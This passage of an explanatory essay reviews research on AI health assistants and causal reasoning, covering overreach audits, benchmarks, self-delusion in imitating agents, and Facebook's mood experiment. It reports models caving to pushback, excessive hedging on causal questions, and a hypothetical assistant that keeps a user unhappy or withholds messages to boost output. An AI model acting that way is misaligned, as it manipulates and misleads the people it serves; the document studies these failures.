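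ChatGPT Health reached Android phones in November (Schwartz, 2026, *ChatGPT Health has finally arrived on Android*). It now also works with Dots, OpenAI's personal agents, which can use health data to offer reminders and suggestions (Faisal, 2026, *ChatGPT Health Comes to Android*). Dots can also send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects (Fortune, December 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...*). An agent with these powers could act on the explanation it gives for a user's bad week. OpenAI describes extra checks before ChatGPT takes an action that could disclose health information to someone else, but these checks protect privacy and don't test whether the action would help the user.

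### An audit of 14,922 explanations

In *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often language models' explanations of someone's unusual day imply more than the available data can justify, which they call *epistemic overreach*. Such an explanation can still be true. If a student walks very little on Tuesday and a model attributes it to stress, the student may well have been stressed, but a step count can't show that.

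The records came from three studies of American college students, StudentLife, GLOBEM and CollegeExperience, which combined phone or wearable data with repeated questions about mood. Zhu and colleagues selected 829 cases, each a day when a student's activity, sleep or mood was at least one standard deviation below that student's recent average. For each case, they gave the models data from that day and the days just before it, at three levels of detail. The lowest level had only activity, sleep and mood. The middle level added signals such as phone use and conversations. The highest level added context such as location and term dates or, in StudentLife, the student's own classes and deadlines.

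They also used two prompts. In the open prompt, they asked what may have contributed to the unusual day and gently reminded the model to separate observations from interpretations and to flag weak evidence. In the bounded prompt, they made these reminders strict rules and barred causes that the model couldn't trace to the data. Three models answered every version, for a total of 829 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 14,922 explanations.

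Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then answered 16 yes-or-no questions about each explanation. The overreach score is the share of questions answered yes, so 0 is the best score. The questions cover five kinds of overreach, and the last column shows the range of scores across the three datasets under the open prompt.

| Kind of overreach | Questions | Example | Score |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
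| Causes | 3 | Treating two things that occurred together as cause and effect | 0.295 to 0.394 |
| Confidence | 3 | Presenting a guess as established | 0.232 to 0.263 |
| Diagnosis | 3 | Inferring burnout or distress | 0.167 to 0.220 |
| Missing context | 3 | Treating missing data as a sign that nothing happened | 0.017 to 0.035 |
| Timing | 4 | Blaming an event that came later | about 0 |

Unsupported causes were the largest problem in every dataset. The models usually described the unusual day correctly and then added a reason that the data didn't support. The StudentLife score of 0.394 is the average share of the three causal questions answered yes, so at least 39% of explanations must have contained a causal error, and probably more did. The low score for missing context is more reassuring, since gaps in a diary can create a false link between mood and work.

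The next table shows the overall score under the open prompt, followed by the score under the bounded prompt.

| | StudentLife | GLOBEM | CollegeExperience |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.121 → 0.066 | 0.054 → 0.042 | 0.090 → 0.060 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.170 → 0.148 | 0.155 → 0.127 | 0.137 → 0.128 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.214 → 0.080 | 0.207 → 0.080 | 0.200 → 0.082 |
| All three models | 0.168 → 0.098 | 0.139 → 0.083 | 0.142 → 0.090 |

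A score of 0.15 means an explanation overreached on two or three of the 16 questions. The bounded prompt reduced the average score by 37% to 42%, but about two-thirds to three-quarters of that reduction came from GPT-5-nano. Qwen's score fell by only 6% to 18%.

Giving the models more data did not reliably help. In StudentLife, the average score under the open prompt was almost the same at all three levels of detail (0.170, 0.167 and 0.168). It fell from 0.164 to 0.125 in GLOBEM and from 0.165 to 0.102 in CollegeExperience, mostly because Llama's score dropped to 0.016 in both datasets. Llama may have become more careful, or it may have explained less, since an answer with no explanation can score zero. GPT-5-nano's score rose slightly with more data in all three datasets. Zhu and colleagues suggest that details such as deadlines give a model material for a plausible story without showing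 what caused the bad day. A personal agent that reads its user's calendar and messages has a lot of such material.

### How far to trust the audit

Claude's instructions ruled out common sense and outside knowledge, so even a tentative suggestion that a deadline kept someone awake could be scored as overreach. Many users would want that suggestion, and a friend or a doctor might well make it. It becomes a problem when the model presents it as a finding or an agent acts on it.

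The score also depends on how well Claude judged the explanations. Two of the researchers checked 100 explanations and agreed with each other 75% of the time on whether there was any overreach. They don't report how often Claude agreed with them. Claude also received a label showing which prompt had produced each explanation, so it may have judged the bounded ones more leniently. Andreasen's study of writers had a similar weakness, since she knew which of the people she was diagnosing were writers.

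The bounded prompt wouldn't necessarily protect the songwriter. One rule forbids the model from asserting that X caused Y unless the data contain both X and Y. The songwriter's diary contains both low mood and good writing, so this rule would allow the assistant to say that one caused the other. Another rule requires cautious wording, but "low mood may help your writing" could still lead an agent to choose the sad playlist.

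The three models were also small, and much weaker than the best models available in December 2026. *AskWearables* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) tested stronger models on a related task, using 100 questions about artificial wearable records for ten people. The records had problems such as missing days. When the models received the raw records, Claude Fable 5.2 answered 98% correctly, GPT-6.2 Astra 96% and Gemini 4 Neon 82%. Most of Gemini's failures happened because it reached the output limit before giving an answer. Five questions had no answer because of missing data. Claude, GPT and Gemini recognised this every time, while Mistral Small 3.1, a weaker model, never did.

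This suggests that stronger models are better at noticing when a number is missing. But the questions covered only facts, such as the number of steps in a week or whether a measure was rising, and not the reasons behind them, so a model could calculate the songwriter's 52% and 28% correctly and still recommend a sad playlist.

### A new watch and a rising heart rate

In January 2026, a Washington Post columnist connected ten years of Apple Watch data, including 29 million steps and 6 million heartbeat measurements, to ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI had just announced in *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026). *I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data*, the column as reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, reports that ChatGPT gave the columnist's heart health an F and advised seeing a doctor about a "notable increase" in resting heart rate. The columnist's doctor disagreed and considered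 the risk of a heart attack very low. The cardiologist Eric Topol called the assessment baseless.

A chart of the decade, made at the columnist's request, showed large swings in resting heart rate whenever the columnist started wearing a new watch. This suggests the watches may have measured heart rate differently. The column doesn't prove that a new watch caused the increase ChatGPT flagged, but ChatGPT had treated the readings as clear evidence about the columnist's health.

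Such a mistake is easy to make because a reading combines the person's true value with the device's error:

change in reading = change in the person + change in the device's error

Suppose someone whose resting heart rate is always 60 beats a minute replaces their watch. The old watch reads 2 beats too low and the new one reads 3 too high, so the recorded rate rises from 58 to 63 although the actual rate hasn't changed. Even averaging millions of readings wouldn't fix this, because averaging reduces random errors but not an error that is the same every night.

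The simplest check is to wear both watches for a couple of weeks. If the new watch reads 5 beats higher on the same nights, the change of watch explains the whole increase. Without this check, software can avoid comparing readings from different devices. AskWearables, the system that Kodathala and colleagues built and tested, compares each reading with the person's last 28 valid days on the same device. After a change of device, it needs at least 14 days before making any comparison. This prevents a false alarm but can also hide a real change. For example, someone who buys a new watch after a frightening illness may have a higher heart rate because of the illness.

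Zhu and colleagues' audit includes a more obvious measurement error. One student's record showed 25.67 hours of sleep in one day, which the researchers had flagged as a day of poor sleep by comparing it with the student's recent average. GPT-5-nano called the figure unusual and suggested possible causes. None of the 16 questions is about whether a reading could be wrong, so a model would not lose marks for explaining an impossible one.

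A new device could also produce the songwriter's original pattern. Suppose a wristband estimates the songwriter's mood instead of the diary. The old wristband labels 20% of days as low and a new one labels 80%, although the songwriter is equally happy throughout. The songwriter switches to the new one on the day they start an album, and the album raises the share of good writing days from 20% to 60%.

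| | Labelled low | Not labelled low |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| 100 days with the old wristband | 20 days, 4 good | 80 days, 16 good |
| 100 days with the new wristband | 80 days, 48 good | 20 days, 12 good |
| All days | 100 days, 52 good | 100 days, 28 good |

The assistant would again find good writing on 52% of low days and 28% of other days, even though the songwriter's mood never changed. Comparing only days recorded by the same wristband removes the link, as comparing only project days did in version A.

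### What the companies answered

The columnist also found that ChatGPT relied heavily on the watch's estimate of VO2 max, the most oxygen a person can use during exercise. Independent researchers have found that Apple's estimates can be too low by an average of 13%. When the columnist repeated the request for a grade, ChatGPT's grades ranged from F to B. Anthropic's Claude gave grades between C and B− and also relied too heavily on the VO2 max estimates.

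OpenAI said it couldn't reproduce the large swings in grades. It said ChatGPT might weight data sources differently from one conversation to the next, and that it was working to make the answers more stable before a wider release. Anthropic said some variation is inherent in chatbots and that Claude can offer only general context for health data. Both companies said their products aren't meant for clinical assessment. Apple said it keeps improving its heart rate measurements, which fits the suspicion that its watches don't all measure in the same way.

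This was one person's experience with an early version, so it is weak evidence of how often such errors occur or whether they still do. By the wider launch in July, OpenAI had newer models that scored better on its test of difficult health tasks, and physicians had tried the product extensively. But OpenAI didn't say in its launch announcement whether ChatGPT now gives the same grade when a question is repeated, or whether it recognises a change of watch.

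### Google's Personal Health Agent

*The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent* (Heydari, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system with three specialised agents. One analyses the user's data, another interprets the results using medical knowledge, and a third acts as a health coach. A further component decides which of them should handle each question. Google presents the system as research, not as a product.

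To find out what people wanted, the team collected 1,370 real questions from sources such as Google Search and the Fitbit forum. Two of its examples show how similar a question about records can be to a question about causes. One user asked for their average resting heart rate on days when their sleep score was above 86, which an assistant can answer from a tally, as with the 52% in the songwriter's diary. Another asked how their steps had affected their resting heart rate in the past month. A tally can't show that effect, because an illness could make someone walk less and also raise their heart rate. The team puts both questions in the same category, "personal data insights".

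The evaluation was unusually large, with more than 7,000 human ratings and about 1,100 hours of work. Data scientists assessed plans for analysing data, doctors assessed interpretations, and users and health coaches assessed conversations. These ratings can show whether an analysis is competent and whether advice seems sensible. None of the ten tasks tested whether the system had identified a true cause, or whether people's health improved after they followed its advice.

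In an example conversation, the system notes that the user has little deep sleep and a low readiness score, and suggests that the two are probably related. Before giving recommendations, it asks about the user's bedtime and evening routine. Questions like these would be useful to the songwriter, because an assistant that asked what else was happening on the low days might learn about the album.

In *Combodied Agents*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) list the lack of "causal intervention modeling" among the limitations of current health agents. They propose agents that predict how a person would respond to each possible action. Such a model would address the right question, but building it would take more than records of what happened.

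### REMI's map of causes

*REMI* (Raman, R and Ragav, 2025) describes a lifestyle assistant that represents causes explicitly. It stores the user's habits and states as points in a diagram, with arrows from causes to effects, and weights each arrow by how strong or certain the link is. In the paper's example, the arrow from a late bedtime to fatigue the next day gets a weight of 0.8 if the user often reports fatigue after going to bed late. But that weight is based on an observed association. REMI could use the same method to draw an arrow from the songwriter's low mood to good writing.

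When a user asks for advice, REMI finds the relevant points and follows the arrows to look for an explanation. If a link is missing, a language model can propose one. The model also scores possible explanations for plausibility and reviews the final choice. REMI then fills in a ready-made plan, such as one for reducing fatigue, with the causes it found.

REMI also tests its explanations by removing a point from the diagram and checking what happens to the outcome. This resembles Pearl's method, in which an intervention erases arrows. But Pearl's method gives the right answer only if the diagram is right, and REMI's test can't detect a wrong arrow because it relies on the same diagram. If the songwriter's diagram has an arrow from low mood to good writing and no point for the album, removing low mood will always predict worse writing.

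In one published example, a user complains of feeling foggy in the afternoon, and their notes mention energy dips between 2 and 4 p.m. "even if I sleep decently". This is some evidence that lack of sleep isn't the whole explanation, but REMI nevertheless recommends a regular bedtime as the first step. It also places coffee in a chain of causes leading to fogginess at 2 p.m., although the only coffee in the log was at 3 p.m.

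REMI scored 0.60 out of 1 for "causal reasoning accuracy" in this example. The measure checks only whether the answer mentions the causes that REMI has already selected, so an answer could score 1 even if every cause was wrong. Across 28 scenarios, REMI scored between 0.4 and 0.8, which means that its answers usually mentioned some of the causes it had selected. An assistant without the diagram scored 0.

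### Whether a proposed link is evidence

A language model can propose a sensible cause because it has learned from a large amount of human writing. Whether the proposal is evidence about one user depends on how much more likely the model would be to make it if the link were real for that user. In terms of odds:

odds after the proposal = odds before × P(proposal | link is real) / P(proposal | link is not real)

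Suppose a model has learned the popular belief about tortured artists and proposes that low mood helps the songwriter. Its input contains the same 52% and 28% whether low mood helps, does nothing or, in a suitably chosen version of the diary, does harm. If it would make the proposal 90% of the time in each case, the fraction is 0.9 / 0.9 = 1 and the odds stay the same. Asking the model to rate its own proposal adds little, because the rating relies on the same beliefs and data.

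General knowledge can still be a good starting point. Where people have run experiments, as they have on caffeine and sleep, a model can report the results. The belief about suffering and art comes more from biographies of famous artists, which probably overrepresent those who suffered dramatically. A model can therefore present a link as plausible because people often write about it, even if nobody has tested it well.

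In REMI's favour, any causal diagram, including those used in Pearl's methods, has to start with someone's assumptions. REMI also shows users the causes behind its advice, so they can object to any that are wrong. Raman and colleagues suggest that a future version could ask about missing links, then observe over several weeks which advice people follow and what happens. That would add new information, but it could still mislead. If the songwriter followed the assistant's advice mainly during album projects, even useless advice would seem to improve the writing.

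A language model would be more useful to the songwriter if the assistant used it to list ways the pattern could arise without low mood helping the songwriting. The list might include a demanding project, exhaustion after a good day's work or a new wristband. The assistant could then ask the songwriter about each one. Discussing a wrong suggestion would take a minute, which is much less harmful than the weeks of unhappiness that could follow from acting on a wrong cause.

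## Language-model agents that must learn causes before acting

When a personal agent acts on its own explanation, the action becomes part of the record it uses to draw its next conclusion. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, show that a model that has learned to imitate people can then mistake its own action for evidence about the world, an error they call self-delusion.

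### A prize, a frog and an expert who knows

In their example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and either arrangement is equally likely. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside. The opened box contains the prize in every record, but the records leave out what the expert knew.

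The model predicts the expert well. Before the expert acts, it gives each box a 50% chance, and once the expert opens box 1, the model correctly predicts a prize. When the model chooses in the expert's place, it picks box 1 at random and again predicts a prize with certainty, although the true chance is 50%.

Bayes' rule shows where the error comes in. Let θ be the box with the prize, a the box someone opens and o what they find. After seeing a and o, the probability of each θ is proportional to

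P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The middle factor is how likely the expert would be to open box a if the prize were in box θ. It is 1 for the right box and 0 for the wrong one, so the choice alone gives away where the prize is. This is correct for the expert, whose choice depended on θ. The model's choice did not depend on θ, so it is an intervention, and the middle factor drops out:

P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

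Before the agent opens the box there is no o, so the formula reduces to P(θ), which is 50%. An agent can learn from the result of its action, but not from the fact that it acted. The same rule applied when the assistant set the songwriter's mood. If the records had included what the expert knew, and the model could see it too, both formulas would give the same answer.

A model that counts its own choices as evidence can grow more confident in an option even when that option fails. Ortega and colleagues simulated 20 rounds of choosing among five options, where the best option pays off 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert picks the best option 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. If the model counts its own choice as evidence, choosing an option multiplies the odds that it is the best, relative to any other option, by 0.6 / 0.1 = 6. A failure divides those odds by only 0.75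 / 0.25 = 3, so the odds still double. The model settled on a wrong option in two of the three runs that counted choices as evidence, and found the best option in all three runs that treated choices as interventions.

### Cancelled dinners in a human assistant's log

Suppose that human assistants used to manage the songwriter's evenings. When the writing was going well, the songwriter told them by phone, and they cancelled the evening's plans on 90% of those days. They also cancelled on 10% of other days, for unrelated reasons. Cancelling has no effect on the writing, which goes well on 40% of days. Over 200 days, the log shows:

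| | Good writing | No good writing | Share good |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Plans cancelled | 72 days | 12 days | 86% |
| Plans kept | 8 days | 108 days | 7% |

The log doesn't contain the phone calls. A model that imitates the log will cancel plans as often as the log shows, on 84 days in 200, but without information about how the writing is going. After each cancellation, it will predict good writing with 86% probability, but the writing will go well on 40% of those days, or about 34 of the 84.

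Further actions make the model more confident. Suppose the human assistants also muted the songwriter's phone, again on 90% of good days and 10% of others. Once the model has cancelled a dinner, its probability of muting the phone rises from 42% to 79%. After doing both, it puts the chance of good writing at 98%, although it has no new information about the writing.

The songwriter may object. Say they send a message that they are stuck, which they do on 10% of good days and 50% of others. The odds of good writing after a cancelled dinner and this message are

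(0.4 / 0.6) × (0.9 / 0.1) × (0.1 / 0.5) = 1.2

which is a probability of 55%. Without the middle factor, the odds are 0.13 and the probability is 12%. The model still thinks a good day more likely than not, because its own cancellation outweighs what the songwriter wrote. Stronger evidence would correct this. If the songwriter sent such messages on only 1% of good days, the two probabilities would be 11% and 1%, and both would point to a bad day. Ortega and colleagues likewise expect the problem to be negligible when observations reveal enough about the hidden state.

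Language models can make the same error because they generate text piece by piece and treat what they have already written as given. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, imagine a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". The model then predicts its next words from text that names Maxwell as the author, so it may repeat the guess as fact. This example illustrates the error but doesn't show how often it happens.

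### Why a longer log would not help

The log leaves out the phone calls, and Douglas and colleagues point out that a larger model or more records of the same kind won't solve that problem. Ortega and colleagues propose a different kind of training, in which the agent chooses an action and an expert who knows the hidden state then shows what they would have done. For the songwriter, a human assistant who had taken the morning's call would have to correct the agent day by day. The old log can't supply these corrections because it doesn't show what would have followed if the agent had cancelled on a day when the human kept the plans. Another day with a cancellation may be a poor comparison because it could have been a better writing day to begin with.

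A second remedy is to retrain the model on its own actions and their results. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeating this eliminates the delusion in their simplified setting, and they show an improvement with small models in simple games. In the songwriter's case, the new records would show good writing on about 34 of 84 cancelled evenings, or 40%. But adding them to the old log would give 106 of 168, or 63%, which is still far too high. The records would need to mark whether the human or the agent had acted. They would also need to include how the writing went, since a model trained only on cancellations would just learn to keep cancelling.

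Companies already train their assistants on the assistants' own outputs, which Douglas and colleagues suggest is one reason such training works. This may have made self-delusion less common in current products. But the training can't show what happens when an agent cancels this songwriter's dinners, and the songwriter's own records would show it only after 84 evenings.

The same paper describes a related mistake, in which the model treats its own action as evidence about who is acting. In a three-round card game, playing three diamonds always wins, and starting with a heart wins half the time whatever follows. Among players who choose at random, only a quarter of those who start with a diamond play two more. Two-thirds of the winners therefore started with a heart, and a model that imitates winners will usually start with one too, although it could win every time by playing three diamonds.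 If past assistants rarely managed to keep a whole week free for an album, a model trained on their logs might avoid trying, even if it could succeed.

### Agents that choose their own experiments

Today's agents can plan tests, run code and revise their conclusions, as well as imitate a log. *ACED*, a benchmark released in October by Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), tests whether they find causes this way. In its harder part, something has gone wrong in a simulated system such as a greenhouse or a hospital ward. The agent has 15 experiments to find out why and recommend a fix, using any of about 25 controls. To be accepted, its answer must include a mostly correct account of the causes and a fix that achieves at least 90% of the improvement from the best known fix.

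The researchers tested 12 models on 54 systems. GPT-6 Astra's answers were accepted in 43% of them, GPT-6.1 Sol's in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5's in 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, stayed below 4%. Scores varied a lot between runs. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 43%, 22% and 31% in three runs on the same systems.

Several of the problems resemble the songwriter's. The table shows how often each model found a working fix, whether or not the model could explain the fix. Opus's figures come from a larger set of 540 systems.

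| What makes the problem hard | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| A hidden common cause makes something look causal (as in version A) | 53% | 61% | 61% |
| The records point in the wrong direction (as in version B) | 38% | 56% | 39% |
| The records leave out some cases (as with missing diary days) | 58% | 56% | 50% |
| A control improves the reported result but not the real one | 72% | 78% | 72% |
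| Two separate causes both need fixing | 2% | 6% | 0% |
| A treatment helps one group and harms another, and there is a second cause | 0% | 6% | 0% |

The models failed at different points. In its first run, Claude Opus 5.5 tested a relevant control on its own in 59% of systems, and in the direction that helps in only 44%. The two GPT models tested a relevant control on its own in the helpful direction in almost 90% of systems, but tried a working fix in only about half, usually because they missed a second control or the right dose. Across all types of agent, those that had tried a working fix recommended it 95% of the time.

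A simple program did almost as well as the best agent, GPT-6 Astra, fixing 51% of systems compared with 53%. The program ranks the controls by how strongly they correlate with the outcome and then tests them. Correlations can therefore be a good guide to what to test, provided that a test follows. The program had the advantage of keeping all its data, while the agents had only their latest result and their own notes. With the full history, GPT-6 Astra's acceptance rate rose from 41% to 56%.

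In the other part of ACED, the question already specifies which cause or decision to examine, and the models do much better. Claude Opus 5.5 got up to 94% of the main tasks right. Gemini 3.1 Pro got up to 90%, although it could repair almost nothing in the harder part. So an assistant might correctly answer "does low mood improve my writing?" when given suitable data, but fail to collect that data on its own. The hardest decisions in this part had to improve one outcome without harming another. An assistant would face the same kind of decision if a user asked for help writing more good songs without becoming unhappier.

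Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Discovery Bench*, reach a similar conclusion with 13 models and variables with meaningless names. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified exactly the right causes in 14 of 15 systems when the researchers supplied experiments that changed one variable and held the others fixed, but in 9 when the experiments left the others free. Across the linear systems, 94.4% of the errors that the researchers could trace arose before the agent had made a comparison that could show which variables were causes.

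GPT-6 Astra found exactly the right causes in all 15 systems used to compare models. When given a written five-step procedure, three models ran controlled experiments, which they had never done unprompted, but their success rates still ranged from 40% to 87%. Every relevant variable in this benchmark is visible, so these results don't show that an agent would suspect a cause missing from the data, such as an album that the diary doesn't mention.

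Older models did worse in *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026). On a score that combines finding true causal links with avoiding false ones, a standard statistical algorithm reached 42.7%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 31.7%, random diagrams 23.6% and GPT-5.4 22.9%. The language models claimed too many links, while the algorithm claimed too few. The researchers call these results a calibration report because random guessing scores so well on the current version of the benchmark.

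### Drones that come back with broken antennas

The songwriter's diary can mislead because the worst days are missing. *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds this problem into a game about designing drones. The agent sees damage only on the drones that survive, and most of these have broken antennas. Strengthening the antenna, the obvious response, is a mistake because a working antenna gives off signals that help the enemy find the drone. Drones with intact antennas are therefore more likely to be missing from the data.

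The game has 14 scenarios, some with missing drones and others with a hidden common cause or noisy measurements. An agent can send out up to 200 drones in ten batches before it submits a final design, which is tested on 1,000 more. Claude Opus 4.5 did best of 30 models, with 68.0% of its drones surviving. The best possible designs achieve 78% to 85%, and the unchanged starting design achieves 49.0%. When the researchers removed the selection bias, the agents' average rose from 63.8% to 72.5%.

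The agents' explanations were worse than their designs. Only 5% to 7% of sessions earned credit for causal reasoning. The exact figure is uncertain because other language models graded the sessions and agreed only moderately on this part, but the agents' behaviour also suggests a lack of understanding. In about 10% of the sessions with the antenna problem, the agent tried a suitably weak antenna and then submitted a strong one, which it would have had no reason to do if it had understood why the weak one worked.

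More computation spent on reasoning didn't reliably help. GPT-5.5 scored 66.8% at its standard setting, 67.8% at a high one and 65.4% at the highest. A hint helped much more. In some early runs, agents could read the scenario's name, which gave away the kind of trap, and survival was 18.5 points higher on average. The researchers removed the name before collecting their main results. The higher survival suggests that the agents could use the idea of a hidden trap but rarely thought of it themselves. If so, it could be worthwhile to ask an assistant directly what the diary might be missing.

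CausalGame appeared in July 2026 and covers GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but not GPT-6 or the Claude 5.5 models. ACED covers those, and its results for incomplete records suggest that the weakness has not disappeared. ACED does not cover Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 Neon, which Kodathala and colleagues tested on wearable data.

### When the right answer is that the data cannot tell

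An assistant with only a two-column diary should decline to say whether low mood helps. But an assistant that declined every causal question would be useless, even for questions that experiments have settled. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment*, Chang (2026) measures both failures, answering without enough evidence and declining too often, with CausalT3, a set of 454 short cases written or checked by experts. Some cases contain a sound causal claim, some contain a trap such as confounding, and some give too little information to decide.

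Chang tested five models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-5.2, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On the simplest cases, all of them rejected at least 96% of the false claims. GPT-4-Turbo accepted 100% of the sound claims, GPT-5.2 90%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 60% and Claude 3.5 Haiku 40%. A model that rejects most claims can therefore seem good at spotting false ones.

Chang then asked the models to judge proposed interventions and told them that their answers were probably wrong, whether or not they were.

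| | Correct at first | Correct answers abandoned | Correct at the end |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.8% | 12.7% | 84.5% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 98.0% | 37.9% | 61.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96.7% | 75.2% | 27.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 81.6% | 75.8% | 20.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 61.8% | 20.7% | 87.2% |

An assistant might correctly warn a songwriter who believes in the tortured artist that their diary proves nothing, then agree to the sad playlist when the songwriter insists. According to the main results of Chang's tests, though, few models changed their answers when a user simply argued for the wrong one. The paper's summary contradicts this, stating that frontier models often changed their answers under such pressure.

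The findings on abstention are harder to trust. When asked what would have happened if something had been different, GPT-5.2 answered that it depended on missing information in 92% of cases. It rejected only 20% of the false claims, while GPT-4-Turbo rejected 75%. Chang concludes that the newer model is paralysed by uncertainty. But another table in the paper classifies only 15% of GPT-5.2's answers as excessively hedged and 59.5% as correct. If 92% of answers were hedged and at most 59.5% were correct, at least 32.5% must have been wrongly hedged, not 15%.

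Patel, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Robustness of LLM-Based Causal Inference*, found that the same model's caution helped. They asked six models which of eight medical variables cause which. Most claimed too many links, such as a direct one from smoking to breathlessness that skips the diseases in between. GPT-5.2 abstained more often in ambiguous cases and scored nearly perfectly. However, the eight variables come from a well-known teaching example that the model may have seen in training, and some prompts contained explicit hints about the causes.

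Chang also tried a remedy in which a second model checks whether an answer follows from the reasoning given for it. The checker isn't given the right answer, so it can catch an assistant that identifies the album as a confounder but still recommends sadness, but not one whose reasoning leaves out the album. GPT-5.2 is the newest model in these results. *CausalT5k* (2026), the larger collection the cases come from, sorts its questions into 18 types, which could help show whether later models have the same weaknesses.

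### Whether a capable agent must already know the causes

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) seems to offer a more optimistic view. It proves that an agent which makes good decisions under a large enough range of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of it. In the paper's example, a doctor moves to a ward where the patients have all received a new treatment. To judge their risks without retraining, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how those diseases produce symptoms. A medical AI that could do the same would need similar knowledge, however its developers had trained it.

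The proof recovers the causal model from the agent's decisions. Suppose an assistant can book a studio for the next morning, which is worthwhile if the chance of good writing today is above 70%. The booking itself doesn't affect today's writing. Someone tells the assistant that they will impose a low mood, and that with probability q they will also guarantee good writing. If p is P(good | do(low)), the chance of good writing is q + (1 − q)p, so a perfect assistant starts booking when q passes

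(0.7 − p) / (1 − p)

This happens at q = 50% in version A, where p is 40%, and at q = 57% in version B, where p is 30%. An assistant that mistook the 52% in version A's diary for the effect of an imposed mood would start at q = 37.5%. An observer can work out the probability implied by the assistant's decisions by varying q and watching when the decision changes. The theorem extends this to every variable that affects the outcome, including hidden ones. If the decisions are slightly worse than perfect, the observer recovers an approximate model.

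The theorem assumes that the agent handles all such changes well, and it doesn't show that any existing assistant does. A songwriter's assistant that had learned only from the diary would start booking at the same q whichever causal story was true, so it would be wrong for at least one of them. Richens and Everitt acknowledge that if the training data isn't enough to identify the causes, an agent can't learn them and so can't be robust.

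The theorem also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect its environment. Booking a studio fits this assumption, but a sad playlist does not. Richens and Everitt expect that the result can be extended, and *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) cites a later paper that, judging by its title, does so. Even with such an extension, the diary would lack the necessary information.

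### Learning to experiment by reading about experiments

Another reason for optimism is that an agent could learn from records how to find causes, even if the records don't show the causes it needs to know. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, trained an agent only to imitate an expert. The expert worked on systems of five linked variables. It first changed each variable to see what happened, then used what it had learned to raise one of them as far as possible.

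In the training examples, variable D never affected variable E. The researchers then gave the agent new systems in which changing D was the best way to raise E. The agent ran its own experiments, discovered the link and came close to the best possible result. Its choices matched the expert's strategy better than one based on correlations.

Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters that had been trained only to predict text. After four worked examples of experiments, it could apply the method to a kind of cause that had not mattered in any of them, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning. The researchers argue that a language model's training data are not purely observational, because they include many accounts of people trying things and explaining the results. They still expect models that learn through active practice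 to do better.

This is consistent with the problem of the cancelled dinners. The expert in these experiments learned about each system through tests that the agent could also see and repeat, whereas the human assistants knew how the writing was going from phone calls that never reached the log. A model that copies the expert's strategy can learn what the expert learned, but it can't find out how the writing is going by copying the assistants' cancellations.

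The result therefore applies only in part to a songwriter's assistant. The diary contains no experiments, but the assistant's general training does, so it may well know how to test whether low mood helps. It would still have to run the test on the songwriter. In the experiments, the agent could change any variable freely, and changing each one once was enough. If the assistant imposed a low mood on the songwriter for a day, the probability of a good writing day would be 40% in version A and 30% in version B. After that one day, the assistant would have made someone unhappy and still hardly know whether the low mood did harm.

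## Systems that change users' moods and preferences

In the cases so far, the assistant's plan failed because low mood didn't improve the writing, or because nobody could tell whether it did. But the plan could work for some people, such as the songwriter in the first section who took refuge in projects when unhappy. That songwriter would write well on 42% of days with an imposed low mood, compared with 28% of days without a low mood. Over 200 ordinary days, 100 of them low, the songwriter has 70 good writing days. An assistant that kept the songwriter low every day would raise that to 84, adding 14 good writing days but also 100 unhappy days. Better causal evidence can't show whether it is acceptable for the assistant to make that trade.

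### Facebook's emotional-contagion experiment

The assistant's plan included holding back a cheerful message until bedtime. Facebook did something similar to 689,003 people for a week in January 2012, by hiding some of their friends' posts. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reports two parallel experiments, one that reduced positive posts in people's News Feeds and one that reduced negative posts. Whenever the feed loaded, the software left out each post of the chosen kind with a probability between 10% and 90%, depending on the user. Control groups lost a similar share of posts, chosen at random.

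A post counted as positive or negative if it contained at least one word from the corresponding list in Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count, the software that Borowiecki later used on composers' letters. The researchers measured the share of positive and negative words in what the users themselves wrote. The table shows the changes in percentage points, compared with the control groups.

| | Positive words | Negative words |
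| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Fewer positive posts in the feed | −0.10 | +0.04 |
| Fewer negative posts in the feed | +0.06 | −0.07 |

These effects are tiny, at most 0.02 standard deviations. People who posted that week wrote about 200 words each, so the largest change amounts to one fewer positive word for every five people. Kramer and colleagues argue that the effects still matter at Facebook's size, where they could change hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day.

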